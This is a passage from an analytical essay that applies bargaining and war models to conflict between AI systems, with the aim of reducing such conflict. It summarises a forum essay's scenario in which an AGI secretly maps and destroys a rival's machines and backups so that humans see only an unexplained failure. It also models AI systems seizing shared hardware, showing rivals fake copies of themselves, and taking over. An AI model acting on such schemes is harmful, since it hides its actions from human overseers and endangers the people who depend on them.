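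Where the concessions end depends on how strongly extra resources improve the odds. Suppose A holds a share x of the hardware and would win a war with probability

xᵏ / (xᵏ + (1 − x)ᵏ).

A larger k gives the bigger side a greater advantage. Suppose A makes all the demands, δ is 0.9 and a war costs B 0.02. If k is 3, an agent with 60 percent of the hardware wins 77 percent of the time. If A starts with that share, it holds 66 percent after five rounds and 85 percent after ten, and takes everything in the twelfth without a fight. If k is ½, an agent with 60 percent of the hardware wins only 55 percent of the time. A then gives some hardware back, and its share settles near 54 percent.

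In the first case, B disappears peacefully, and each concession is rational because B gets as much from conceding as it would from fighting. If war were more costly to B, it would concede more each round to avoid war and would disappear sooner. A high cost of war can therefore prevent fighting without protecting the weaker agent.

War becomes possible when a small transfer abruptly changes each side's odds of winning. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded that Finland give up a few small islands that Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a destructive war followed. An AI system's odds might jump in a similar way if it gained control of the only factory that makes a key component, or got the last chips it needed to train a much stronger model.

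The size of the jump needed to cause war depends on how much the sides lose by fighting. In Fearon's model, any jump can cause war if the sides are patient enough, because each suffers a fixed, one-time loss that becomes negligible compared with an endless future. Powell assumes that war destroys a fraction d of the stake in every later period as well, and finds that the jump must then be at least d/(1 − d). If war destroys 20 percent of the stake, A's chance of winning has to jump by at least 25 percentage points, but if war destroys 2 percent, about 2 points is enough. Two agents that could capture each other's chips almost undamaged would therefore have to be careful about even minor transfers.

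### Whether preemptive attack is the default

Some writers expect AI systems to attack each other by default. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, A. Nobody argues that a preemptive strike is the most rational strategy for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that has rivals, because any AGI could betray an agreement and so none can trust the others. In the essay's scenario, the attacker would secretly map its rival's machines and backups, then destroy them all at once, perhaps within seconds, using drones or unwitting people to reach disconnected copies. Humans would see only that an advanced AI system had failed for no apparent reason.

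The conclusion follows if the attack works as described. If a first strike always succeeds, p_f is 1 and p_s is 0, so the first-strike advantage is 1 and no division can keep the peace unless fighting costs as much as the whole stake. But according to the essay, hidden or encrypted copies might survive, and an attacker would wait until it had found every one. An attacker that can never be sure it has found them all might wait indefinitely. An attack is justified only if the gain from striking first exceeds the cost of fighting, so the possibility of betrayal is not enough by itself.

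A. Nobody also argues that a single AGI built to destroy the others would force all of them to attack, even if 99 percent preferred to cooperate. In the earlier example with a total cost of 0.3, an agent does better to attack only if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival is about to strike. A 1 percent chance is far below that. Attacking peaceful agents would also not stop the hostile one, and it would remove potential allies against it. The essay compares the situation to the spread of nuclear weapons, but nuclear-armed states have not used those weapons on each other.

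*The Polarity Problem* makes a more careful case. In its model, one AI system is ahead of another, and its attack succeeds if it is ready before the laggard has caught up and prepared a defense. That is,

attack time < lag + defense time.

The leader is almost certain to succeed if the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes about 6 days, and a defense takes about 3. Its chance of success is about 0.3 percent if the lag averages 15 days and an attack takes about 30.

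In the model, the leader usually attacks unless failure carries a heavy penalty. Suppose victory is worth 1 to the leader and leaving the laggard alone is worth 0.6. If a failed attack still leaves the leader with 0.5, it attacks whenever its chance of success is above 20 percent. If a failed attack leaves it with nothing, it attacks only if that chance is above 60 percent. Uncertainty about who is ahead makes attacks less likely. So does having more rivals, because an attacker has to defeat all of them to rule alone.

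This model assumes that the two systems don't bargain, on the grounds that a laggard gains nothing from concessions if the leader would still profit from attacking afterwards. The first-strike condition tests whether the leader would. If the first-strike advantage is smaller than C, some division leaves the leader better off than an attack would, so a concession can prevent one.

The case for attacking a growing rival is stronger, because if power shifts fast enough, even a fairly high cost of war may not prevent an attack. But it applies only to an agent that expects to lose ground. A leader whose automated research is widening its lead gets stronger by waiting, while the laggard must act soon or lose its chance. Suppose the laggard would win 20 percent of the time now and never later, and δ is again 0.9. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most everything in the present period, which is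 worth 0.1. If a war would cost it 0.02, attacking is worth 0.18, so it attacks even though it will probably lose. If a war would cost it 0.15, attacking is worth only 0.05, and the leader can keep the peace by giving it half of what the present period produces.

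## How uncertainty about strength turns cheap fighting into likely fighting

Private information about strength can lead two agents to fight, and so can a first-strike advantage or a shift in power, even when each agent knows the other's strength exactly. If A doesn't know how strong B is, it doesn't know which settlements both would prefer to fighting, and a demand that a weak B would accept may drive a strong B to fight. How often this happens depends on the total cost of fighting, C, compared with A's uncertainty.

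### A demand made without knowing the rival's strength

Suppose A makes a single demand for a share x of the stake, and B either accepts or fights. B knows p, A's chance of winning. A knows only that p is equally likely to be anywhere in a band of width w.

B accepts if the share it keeps, 1 − x, is at least what it expects from fighting, 1 − p − c_B. So it fights when p is below x − c_B. A higher demand gives A more if B accepts, but B fights across a larger part of the band.

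To find A's best demand, suppose A raises it by a tiny amount ε. Let b be the width of the part of the band in which B accepts. With probability b/w, B still accepts and A gains ε. With probability ε/w, the increase turns acceptance into war. In that case B had been only just willing to accept, so A was getting p + c_B and now gets p − c_A, a loss of C. The increase is worthwhile if

ε × b/w > C × ε/w,

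that is, as long as b is larger than C. A stops when b equals C. B then accepts in a part of the band of width C and fights in the rest, so

chance of war = (w − C)/w = 1 − C/w.

If C is at least w, A's best demand is one that B accepts even when B is as strong as it can be, so there is no war. Reed published a model of this kind in 2003, and Fey and Ramsay confirm in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* that the single demand always prevents war only if C is at least w.

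When C is below w, the best demand is the top of the band minus A's own cost, which is what a war would be worth to A if B were as weak as possible. For a stake of 100, a band from 0.4 to 0.8 and equal costs, the results are:

| Total cost of fighting | A's demand | Chance of war | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.5 | 97.5% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 78 | 90% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 75 | 75% | 7.5 |
| 20 | 70 | 50% | 10.0 |
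| 30 | 65 | 25% | 7.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 0% | 0 |

The last column is the chance of war multiplied by the cost of a war, or C(1 − C/w). When C is very small, war is almost certain but wastes little, and when C is very large, war doesn't happen. The product is largest when C is half of w, because a war is then costly enough to do real damage but not costly enough to make A cautious.

A is willing to run a 90 percent risk of war because war costs it little. When C is 4, A could demand 42 and be sure that B would accept. Demanding 78 is worth more, 58.2 on average, because a refusal would likely lead to a war that costs A only 2 and that A wins more often than not.

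Patience makes war more likely here. In the earlier estimate for a physical fight, the same six-month loss came to 25 percent of the stake for agents that look one year ahead and 1.25 percent for agents that look 20 years ahead. With w at 0.4, the chance of war is 38 percent for the first group and 97 percent for the second.

Better information narrows w, which lowers the chance of war just as raising the cost of war C does, because only the ratio C/w matters. If C is 2 percent of the stake, the chance of war is 95 percent when w is 0.4, 50 percent when w is 0.04 and zero when w is 0.02. Digital agents could easily face a wide band of uncertainty. Hacking ability can jump from one model to the next, so an agent that didn't know which model its rival was running could hardly guess its own chances of winning.

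The smooth rise in the chance of war depends on the assumption that every value in the band is equally likely. If p is instead either 0.4 or 0.8, with equal odds, A chooses between a safe demand that B always accepts and a high one that B accepts only if it is weak. The high demand is better whenever C is below 0.4, so the chance of war is 50 percent whether C is 0.01 or 0.39. Within that range, lowering C makes war less wasteful without making it more likely.

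### Why B cannot simply say how strong it is

A strong B would like A to know that it is strong, since A would then demand less. But a weak B would also gain from claiming to be strong. Fearon proved that if B loses nothing by making an announcement and A doesn't choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. The proof covers uncertainty about B's cost of fighting, but the reasoning also applies to strength, because if some statement led A to demand less, B would make it whether it was strong or weak.

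Proof of strength can also give away the strength itself. On the eve of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Two such estimates leave no deal that both sides prefer to war if they add up to more than 1 + C. If the Russians put their chances at 95 percent, for example, C would have had to exceed 45 percent of the stake. Japan knew much more than Russia about both armies, and Fearon argues that showing Russia this information might have won concessions. It would also have helped Russia prepare. An agent that reveals the software flaw it would use in an attack has the same problem. (The next section discusses ways for AI systems to prove their strength.)

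Secrets about strength may not have caused many wars between states. If they had, leaders who saw an opponent stand firm should often have lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning. Fearon knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revised their view of how willing an opponent was to fight. He suggests that leaders may have disagreed about their chances mainly because war is too complicated for people to predict well, even from the same facts. Digital agents built on similar models might reason alike from the same facts, which would remove this source of disagreement. But each would still have flaws, backups and plans that the other didn't know about, so they could still disagree about their chances.

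### When only the cost is uncertain

Cheap fighting has a different effect if A knows its chance of winning but doesn't know how much a fight would cost B. Suppose c_B lies anywhere between 0 and k, with every value equally likely, and A's own cost is a fixed fraction a of k. If A demands p + z, B fights when c_B is less than z, which has probability z/k. A's expected value is

(z/k)(p − ak) + (1 − z/k)(p + z) = p + (1 − a)z − z²/k.

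This is largest at z = k(1 − a)/2, so as long as a is below 1,

chance of war = (1 − a)/2.

The chance of war does not depend on the size of k. Suppose p is 0.6 and a is one half. A demands 0.70 if k is 0.4 and 0.61 if k is 0.04. The chance of war is 25 percent in both cases, because A's uncertainty shrinks along with the costs and A scales down its demand to match. Lower costs are therefore an improvement with no downside, since the expected loss falls from about 6 percent of the stake to about 0.6 percent.

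The chance of war does change if the cost of fighting falls for only one side, and it rises only if that side is A, which makes the demands. If A's cost falls to zero and B's possible costs stay the same, the chance rises from 25 to 50 percent. If B's possible costs are halved and A's cost stays the same, a rises to 1 and the chance falls to zero, because A makes a demand that B always accepts.

Misjudging an opponent's willingness to fight can still do great harm. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg," and German leaders gave the warnings little weight because they knew Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing.

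For digital agents, the most important private information about the cost of fighting may concern their goals. A rival can estimate from satellite pictures how many data centers an agent might lose, but it cannot see whether the agent looks one year ahead or 20, how much it dislikes risk, or how much it cares about people who might be hurt. Each of these can change the agent's cost of fighting many times over.

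Fey and Ramsay consider uncertainty about costs "relatively benign," because a simple rule can prevent war however low the costs are. If both sides know p, A's chance of winning, an arbitrator can propose that A get p and B get 1 − p without knowing either side's costs. Fighting would give each side the same share on average, minus its cost, so both accept.

Under that rule, an agent with low fighting costs gets no better terms than one with high costs, though it would if both sides knew the costs. Fey and Ramsay show that when costs are private, agents with low costs can expect to do better than agents with high costs only if there is some chance of war. In every bargaining procedure they consider, an agent with a lower cost is at least as likely to end up fighting as one with a higher cost.

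### What any bargaining procedure can achieve

The high chance of war might arise because a single take-it-or-leave-it demand is a crude way to negotiate. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, can test this by working out what every possible procedure could achieve, including long negotiations, exchanges of messages and mediation. It relies on the revelation principle, according to which a neutral referee could reproduce any procedure's outcome by asking each side for its private information and applying a fixed rule that gives neither side a reason to lie.

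Suppose such a rule always leads to peace. It cannot give a better deal to a side that reports greater strength, because a weak side would then report the same and run no risk by doing so. Each side must therefore expect the same share whatever its strength, and that share has to be large enough for the side to accept even when it is as strong as it can be. Peace can be guaranteed only if

(what the strongest possible A expects from war) + (what the strongest possible B expects from war) ≤ 1.

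According to *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu, 2021), ruling out war requires enough of the resource to satisfy the strongest type on both sides. If there is enough, a fixed division that ignores all private information will rule out war, but otherwise every procedure leaves some chance of it.

In the earlier example, where A knows only that p is between 0.4 and 0.8, suppose that fighting costs each side 0.1. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war. The strongest possible B wins with probability 0.6, so it also expects 0.5. These add up to 1, so a rule that always divides the stake equally prevents war. In general, the best procedure can guarantee peace when C is at least w/2, while a demand by A does so only when C is at least w. At C = 0.2, the procedure guarantees peace, while A's demand carries a 50 percent chance of war. But A expects 0.55 from making its own demand and only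 0.5 from the equal split, so it would accept the split only if it couldn't make the demand or had some other reason not to.

The condition is harder to meet when both sides have secrets, because both may be confident at the same time. Suppose the strongest possible A would beat an average B 70 percent of the time, and the strongest possible B would do equally well against an average A. If the strongest A faces the strongest B and fighting costs each side 0.01, each expects to get 0.69 from fighting, which adds up to 1.38 from a stake of 1. Both expectations are rational, because each side knows that it is strong but doesn't know that its rival is too. Only a combined cost C of at least 0.4 would guarantee peace.

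Fey and Ramsay note that an outsider could make up the difference, which in this example is 0.38, more than a third of the value of everything in dispute. The cheaper fighting is for two AI systems, the more humans would have to pay to get them to settle.

Liu shows how the condition changes when the decision-makers bear only part of the cost of war. If a single program decides for each side and bears half of that side's cost, C in this example would have to reach 0.8 instead of 0.4. Divided AI systems are therefore harder to keep at peace than unified ones when they are uncertain of each other's strength, and they may fight even when they know it.

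### How likely conflict is under the best procedure

Bester and Wärneryd (2006) found a similar condition in *Conflict and the Social Contract* for fights that destroy a fraction d of the stake. If S is the sum of the two strongest types' expected chances of winning, peace can be guaranteed only if S(1 − d) ≤ 1. Since S is always less than 2, an equal split keeps the peace whenever a fight would destroy more than half the stake, no matter what the two sides know.

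They also calculated how often the sides would fight under the procedure that makes conflict as rare as possible. In their example, each agent has one of four levels of strength, all equally likely. The strongest expects to win about 70 percent of the time, so peace can be guaranteed only if a fight destroys at least 29 percent of the stake. The first two columns below come from the paper, and the third is their product:

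| Share of the stake a fight destroys | Lowest possible chance of conflict | Expected loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 29% or more | 0% | 0 |
| 27% | 11% | 3.0 |
| 25% | 21% | 5.4 |
| 20% | 41% | 8.3 |
| 15% | 53% | 8.0 |
| 10% | 83% | 8.3 |
| close to 0% | at least 94% | close to 0 |

The pattern is much the same as with a single demand, although the expected loss stays level for a while before it falls. Bester and Wärneryd prove that as the destruction approaches zero, the chance of conflict under any procedure approaches at least the chance that one or both agents are stronger than the weakest type, which is 15 in 16 here. If strength can take any value in a range, the limit is 1. Near-certain war when fighting destroys very little would therefore happen even without the take-it-or-leave-it demand, and better negotiation can't prevent it as long as the uncertainty about strength remains.

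In the example, when a fight would destroy 27 percent of the stake, only agents of equal strength fight, and they fight more often the stronger they are. Two agents of the highest strength fight 74 percent of the time, and two of the lowest strength never fight. When fighting would destroy less, the pattern becomes irregular, and a stronger opponent sometimes makes conflict less likely.

Peace is harder to guarantee when agents are more likely to be weak, because a strong agent then expects an easy victory and needs a larger share to settle. Free security tools that strengthened the weakest agents could therefore help keep the peace, as long as they didn't also strengthen the strongest. Greater uncertainty about strength, meaning a wider spread of possible strengths around the same average, also makes peace harder to guarantee if each additional unit of strength adds less to an agent's chance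 of winning than the last.

These results assume that a neutral party designs the procedure. If one of the agents makes the proposal and has private information, the proposal gives its rival information. *Peace Through Side Payments* (Lu, Lu and Riis, 2026) studies this in a contest where the side that spends more resources wins and neither side gets its spending back. Each side knows how much it values the prize but not how much its rival does.

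In one version, the first side offers the second a payment to stay out of the contest. A range of payments can lead to peace, but none of them is secure, because a first side that values the prize very highly could gain by offering a little less if its rival responded favorably. In the other version, the first side asks to be paid to stay out. Peace can then be secure in some cases, but only if the payment equals the lowest value the second side might place on the prize. Lu and colleagues contrast this with a neutral mediator, who can secure peace with many proposals. Their contest concerns the value of the prize, not military strength, so it gives little indication of how large the effect would be between AI systems.

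### How a higher cost can invite challenges

In the models so far, only one side makes demands. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) let both sides make demands at once and find that a higher cost of conflict can make conflict more likely.

In the simplest version of the model, two equally strong sides each hold half of a disputed territory. Each can leave things as they are or challenge by irreversibly occupying a larger share. If only one side challenges, the other can concede or fight. If both challenge, they fight. A challenger also faces a penalty, such as sanctions, and only the challenger knows how large it is. For a digital agent, a challenge might mean taking over unused machines in a shared data center, and the penalty might be losing business with the humans who own the building.

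Suppose each side values territory in proportion to its size, a fight costs each side c, and a lone challenger wins a fight with probability 0.5 + f. The other side would win with probability 0.5 − f, so it concedes as long as it keeps at least 0.5 − f − c. The challenger can therefore claim 0.5 + f + c, a gain of f + c over the half it already holds, and this gain rises with the cost of fighting.

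If the rival challenges too, the challenger gets 0.5 − c. Had it stayed put, it would have had to concede and would have kept 0.5 − f − c, so its gain is only f. If each side challenges with probability q, challenging is worth f + (1 − q)c before its price. Suppose the price lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each side challenges when its price is below what the challenge is worth, so q = f + (1 − q)c, which gives

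q = (f + c)/(1 + c).

Once c exceeds 0.5 − f, a lone challenger can claim everything and has nothing more to gain from a higher cost. The formula then becomes q = 0.5/(1 + c), which falls as c rises. With f at 0.1, the results are:

| Cost of conflict to each side | Most a lone challenger can claim | Chance that each side challenges | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61% | 11% | 1% |
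| 0.1 | 70% | 18% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 25% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 36% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 28% | 8% |

Conflict happens only when both sides challenge, each hoping that the other will concede. Baliga and Sjöström use this to explain why there were so many provocations during the Cold War, even though a war would have been enormously costly. When Khrushchev was asked during the Berlin crisis whether the city was worth a war to the Soviet Union, he said no, but told his American visitor that the Americans would have to be the ones to cross a frontier. In 1962, China and India both challenged. Each had pushed troops into mostly unoccupied mountains and could not back down, so they fought a war that neither had wanted.

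This is the opposite of the result for uncertain strength, where a higher cost always makes war less likely, until war never happens. The results differ because the models differ in what the sides don't know and when they make their demands. Baliga and Sjöström assume that each side knows how strong the other is, so a lone challenger can calculate exactly how much its rival will concede. A challenger that misjudged its rival's strength could also end up fighting a rival that had made no challenge.

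The result also differs from the earlier case, in which two agents demand shares of C at the same time and the chance of a clash doesn't depend on C. There, everything the agents could gain or lose was proportional to C. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the cost of making a challenge stays the same when the cost of fighting, c, falls, so fewer challenges are worth making. If the cost of a challenge fell in proportion to c, and a lone challenger had no advantage in a fight, the chance of conflict would again be the same for every value of c.

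### Fear and the lack of fear

A side may challenge because it fears that its rival will, or because it is confident that its rival won't. Fear is the motive if a side gains more by challenging when its rival also challenges than when it doesn't, and each side then becomes more aggressive when it expects aggression from the other. If a side gains more when its rival doesn't challenge, the motive is confidence, and a side that expects a challenge holds back.

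For the risk-neutral sides in the last example, the gain is f if the rival challenges and f + c if it doesn't, so aggression always comes from a lack of fear. Fear can take over only if each additional piece of territory is worth less than the last, because losing most of what one has then hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. Suppose each side values a share x at √x, and measure the cost of conflict on the same scale:

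| Cost of conflict to each side | Lone challenger's chance of winning | Gain if the rival challenges | Gain if the rival stays put | Source of aggression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.23 | lack of fear |
| 0.05 | 90% | 0.40 | 0.29 | fear |
| 0.3 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.29 | lack of fear |

In the second row, a side that stays put while its rival challenges has to give up nearly everything, and a fight would cost it little, so it does better to challenge as well. In the third row, a fight is so costly that a side would rather concede. Baliga and Sjöström prove the general rule: fear drives aggression when conflict is cheap and moving first brings a large advantage, and lack of fear drives it otherwise. With √x and a cost of 0.05, the switch comes when a lone challenger would win about 78 percent of the time. Above a cost of about 0.21, aggression never comes from fear, whatever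 the advantage. (The paper states at one point that the advantage needed for fear to take over falls as conflict gets costlier, but its own equations imply that it rises.)

Cyberattacks between digital agents could fit the second row, since they may use few resources and favor whoever moves first. To fit that row, the agents would also have to value each additional unit of resources less than the last, which would make them cautious about gambles. This caution widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, but it can also make an agent challenge first because it is afraid of losing what it has.

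Reassurance helps when fear drives aggression, because a side that no longer expects a challenge has less reason to make one. When aggression comes from a lack of fear, reassurance invites a challenge, so a side does better to look tough. In earlier work, Baliga and Sjöström found that outside extremists can start a conflict by sending messages that alarm both sides, but only when fear drives aggression. They also found that when aggression comes from a lack of fear, outside pacifists can sometimes prevent a conflict by persuading one side to back down.

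A defense that makes conflict much less damaging can lead agents to stop exploiting each other's caution and start fearing each other's first move. This might happen if two agents protected their data centers so well that a fight would do little damage. A smaller improvement by one side is safer when conflict would already do fairly little damage, because that side becomes less willing to concede, which leaves its rival with less to gain from a challenge.

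The prospect of future disputes can restrain both sides. In one of Baliga and Sjöström's examples, each side has a 20 percent chance of challenging if they meet only once, so the chance of conflict is 4 percent. If they know they will meet again and care as much about the second meeting as the first, neither challenges in the first. A side that had lost territory in the first meeting would have less to lose and more to regain, so it would be a more aggressive opponent in the second.

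The model leaves out surprise attacks. In the model, a side that stays put can always avoid a fight by conceding, but an agent whose machines suddenly come under attack may have no chance to concede. Baliga and Sjöström note that if surprise attacks led directly to conflict, fear could cause aggression even when conflict was very costly.

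## What it costs to make and keep a deal

Two agents that would both gain from a settlement still have to agree on terms, check each other's claims and make sure neither breaks the agreement. This takes computing power, equipment and time. Let M be the total cost of this work to the two sides, as a share of the stake. As with the cost of an armed peace, both can gain from settling only if M < C.

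Suppose the stake is 100, p is 0.6 and a fight costs each side the same amount. Inspecting each other's data centers costs them 1 at the start, and monitoring costs 0.2 a year for ten years, so M is 3.

| Kind of fight | C | A needs at least | B needs at least | Left to divide after a deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that leaves the hardware intact | 2 | 59 | 39 | 97 | no deal |
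| Strikes on data centers | 25 | 47.5 | 27.5 | 97 | deal, with 22 to spare |

In the first case the agents fight, because a deal would cost them 3 and save them 2.

Some deals also break down. If a deal has probability q of ending in the same fight anyway, it saves (1 − q)C on average, so it is worthwhile only if M < (1 − q)C. With M at 3 and q at 0.2, C has to exceed 3.75. When C is small, agents might do better with lighter monitoring. At C = 2, monitoring that costs 0.5 and prevents half of the fights saves them a net 0.5 on average.

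### How AI systems could make deals almost free

If M were a hundredth of a percent of the stake, agents would gain from avoiding even a fight that cost them 2 in total. Clifton doesn't estimate the cost of a deal, but gives one reason for optimism about conflict: AI systems may be much better than people at proving private information and binding themselves to a promise. Both abilities could lower M.

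An agent could prove its commitments by letting a rival inspect a copy of it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, suggest a way to do this without revealing everything. Each agent puts a copy of itself in a sealed computing environment, where the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies report back only what the agents have agreed to reveal, and if one tries to pass on anything else, the environment deletes its contents. This requires no mediator, but both agents must trust the environment.

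Once the agents know each other's strength, they can divide the stake according to the predicted result of a war, as under the arbitrator's rule described earlier. If the odds are hard to calculate, they could simulate the war and accept the result.

The agents could also build a joint successor, a new AI system whose goal is to carry out the agreement, and give it control of their hardware. Clifton calls this a "value handshake". It would stop a rising agent from breaking its promises once it is stronger, because it would no longer control the hardware it needs to do so. Most of the cost would come at the start, when each side has to check that the successor is what it appears to be and that the other side has handed over its hardware.

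### The theorem on conditional disclosure

An agent that can prove its strength usually has a reason to do so. If the strongest agents disclose their strength, a rival will assume that those who stay silent are weaker. The next strongest then disclose too, and so on, until only the weakest have nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unraveling.

A deal can fail when proof of strength also reveals a weakness. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, which are equally likely from Country 1's point of view. Suppose Country 1 would gain 5 from a sneak attack on the right place and lose 8 from one on the wrong place. A blind attack would lose 1.5 on average, so Country 1 doesn't try. But inspectors who came to assess the army would also see the weak point, and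 Country 1 would then know where to attack.

A strong Country 2 therefore refuses inspection, however small the damage from a sneak attack would be. Country 1 makes the only offer, so if an inspection showed that Country 2 was strong, Country 1 would offer just what Country 2 could get by fighting. Country 2 would gain nothing to make up for exposing its weak point. Without an inspection, if Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it demands more than a strong Country 2 will accept, and a strong Country 2 goes to war.

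Conditional disclosure solves this problem. Country 2 reveals its information only if Country 1 has bound itself to an agreement that includes not attacking the weak point. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each agent submits a device, which is a rule that determines what the agent reveals and does based on the devices the others submit. They prove that a feasible outcome can be an equilibrium, meaning no agent gains by switching devices, if it gives each agent at least what it could expect if the others did their best to punish it. This condition must hold whatever the agent's private information is. If all the devices match, the agents disclose everything and carry out the agreement. If one agent submits a different device, the others withhold their information from it and punish it.

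When the agents could lie about their strength, as in the earlier example with secrets on both sides, only a C of at least 0.4 could guarantee peace. With conditional disclosure, the strongest A and the strongest B would learn that they were equally strong and could split the stake evenly. A strong agent would still get 0.7 on average, because it would get more from weaker rivals. Any C above zero is then enough for a peaceful equilibrium, provided that disclosure costs nothing.

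The theorem assumes that agents cannot falsify what they disclose, that their commitment devices bind them and can respond to each other, and that they share a source of random numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton present this as an ideal standard, which neither human institutions nor AI systems met at the time. The theorem doesn't show that agents would choose a peaceful equilibrium, since some wasteful outcomes are equilibria too.

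Devices that cooperate only with exact matches would be fragile, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that cooperates with any program that would disclose and cooperate in return. It checks this by simulating the other program, which may be simulating it. To avoid an endless loop, it cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε at each level of simulation. A rival can exploit this, but its gain is at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. With ε at 1 percent, that is about 2 percent of the stake, which is as much as all of C in a fight where C is low. Lowering ε reduces the possible gain but makes the simulations run longer.

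### Why checking may stay expensive

An agent could show its rival one program and run another. DiGiovanni and Clifton list this as an obstacle to using their method, and it matters most when fighting is cheap. Suppose two equally strong agents agree to split the stake evenly, and an agent that accepts a fake copy ends up with nothing. If f is the chance of a fake, the deal is worth (1 − f)/2 to an honest agent, while a fight is worth (1 − C)/2. The agent accepts only if

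f < C.

When C is half the stake, an agent would accept the deal even with a 49 percent chance of deception, but when C is 2 percent of the stake, it has to be at least 98 percent sure that the copy is genuine. So when C is lower, agents have less money to spend on verification but need it to be more reliable.

Agents from different developers may be unable to read each other's commitments, which could be hidden among the billions of numbers in a neural network. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that developers may have to coordinate in advance to make these commitments readable. Clifton adds that expensive simulations may be the only way to find out how willing very complex agents are to fight.

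Inspection tools also take time to build. In the earlier race between two agents that double their hardware every year, an agent that stopped growing for two months to work on the tools would lower its chance of winning from 50 to about 47 percent. That is more than the total loss from a mild fight. The agents could avoid this by pausing together, but they would need a deal to do that.

Partial progress might make conflict worse. Clifton warns that an agent with better ways to bind itself can make its threats more believable, so it may make more of them and have to carry some out.

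### Demands locked in too early

Even with perfect verification, two agents can commit to incompatible demands before either has checked what the other has done. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

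Each agent could promise to back down if their demands clashed, but it might fear that a rival who saw this promise would demand more. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes another tactic, in which an agent blocks incoming information until it is ready to commit. A rival then gains nothing by committing early to a high demand, because the agent won't see it. This tactic is risky because both agents might use it.

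A small model shows how the cost of fighting affects the temptation to commit. Suppose two equally strong agents dispute 100 units, and each either locks in a demand for 60 or stays flexible. Two flexible agents split the stake evenly, and a flexible agent takes 40 if its rival has locked in 60. Two agents that have both locked in fight, which costs each of them c. Locking in gains 10 if the rival is flexible, and 10 − c if it is not, because the agent gets 50 − c from the fight instead of 40. If the rival locks in with probability q, the average gain is

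10 − qc.

If both agents reason alike, each locks in with probability 10/c, which makes the two choices equally good. When c is 25, that is 40 percent, and the agents fight 16 percent of the time. (Below a c of 10, a flexible agent would rather fight than accept 40, so the demand no longer works.)

### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that cannot rule out a failed negotiation may still be able to make failure less destructive. In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off, no matter how the original bargaining would have gone. The agents don't have to agree on what a fair division would be.

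The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. Agent A demands a 50 percent share, while agent B demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Under a safe Pareto improvement, both keep their demands but agree that if the demands are incompatible, each will try to take over without using the device. A simulated war would replace even that fight.

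A surrogate goal can reduce the harm done when threats are carried out. An agent builds a successor that dislikes some harmless event, such as a rival simulating clouds, and that gives in to threats of this event as readily as to threats against what the agent really values. An extortionist can then threaten to simulate clouds. If the successor refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the agent loses nothing it originally valued.

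Self-interested agents might still refuse to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines agents that act on possibly mistaken beliefs about each other. Each agent submits a program that can read the other program's code. If the programs' demands clash, each names a set of fallback outcomes it would accept instead, and they choose one that appears in both sets.

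Under certain assumptions, this guarantees each agent at least what it would get from its least favorite efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no agent can do better without another doing worse. In the paper's example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their users. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth 0 to both. If each assistant insists on its own user's favorite slot, both users get 0. With the guarantee, each user gets 1 instead, the same as if their assistant had given in.

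An agent can offer such a fallback without rewarding aggression, because the fallback gives its rival no more than the rival would have got from conceding completely or from the conflict itself, whichever is better for the rival.

However, the guarantee achieves nothing when the agents would lose little by fighting. If they can divide the stake in any way, each one's least favorite efficient outcome is to get none of it, so the guaranteed minimum is 0. A war between equals that takes 1 from each is still worth 49 to each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents don't always have an incentive to go beyond the minimum. The guarantee helps when conflict is worse than surrender, for instance because it would also destroy things outside the stake. If a war would leave each agent with −30, the guarantee raises both to at least 0.

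The proof assumes that the agents can read each other's code exactly, know each other's payoffs and choose their programs independently. They must also be certain that a rival won't punish them for offering a fallback. In a research agenda published in 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists several open questions about these assumptions:

- One agent may commit first and influence the other. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument survives this, but the group has still to check it.
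- An agent might look only at whether its rival uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against those that do.
- The 2024 program offers its fallback to any rival that uses the same kind of program, so a rival loses little by becoming more aggressive. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but nobody has worked out the details.
- Agents have to verify how a rival would have behaved in situations that never arise. Surrogate goals might avoid this, if a rival only needs to check that the goal has changed.

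According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals*, the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time researchers work on the subject in total.

### Whether cheaper failure invites harder bargaining

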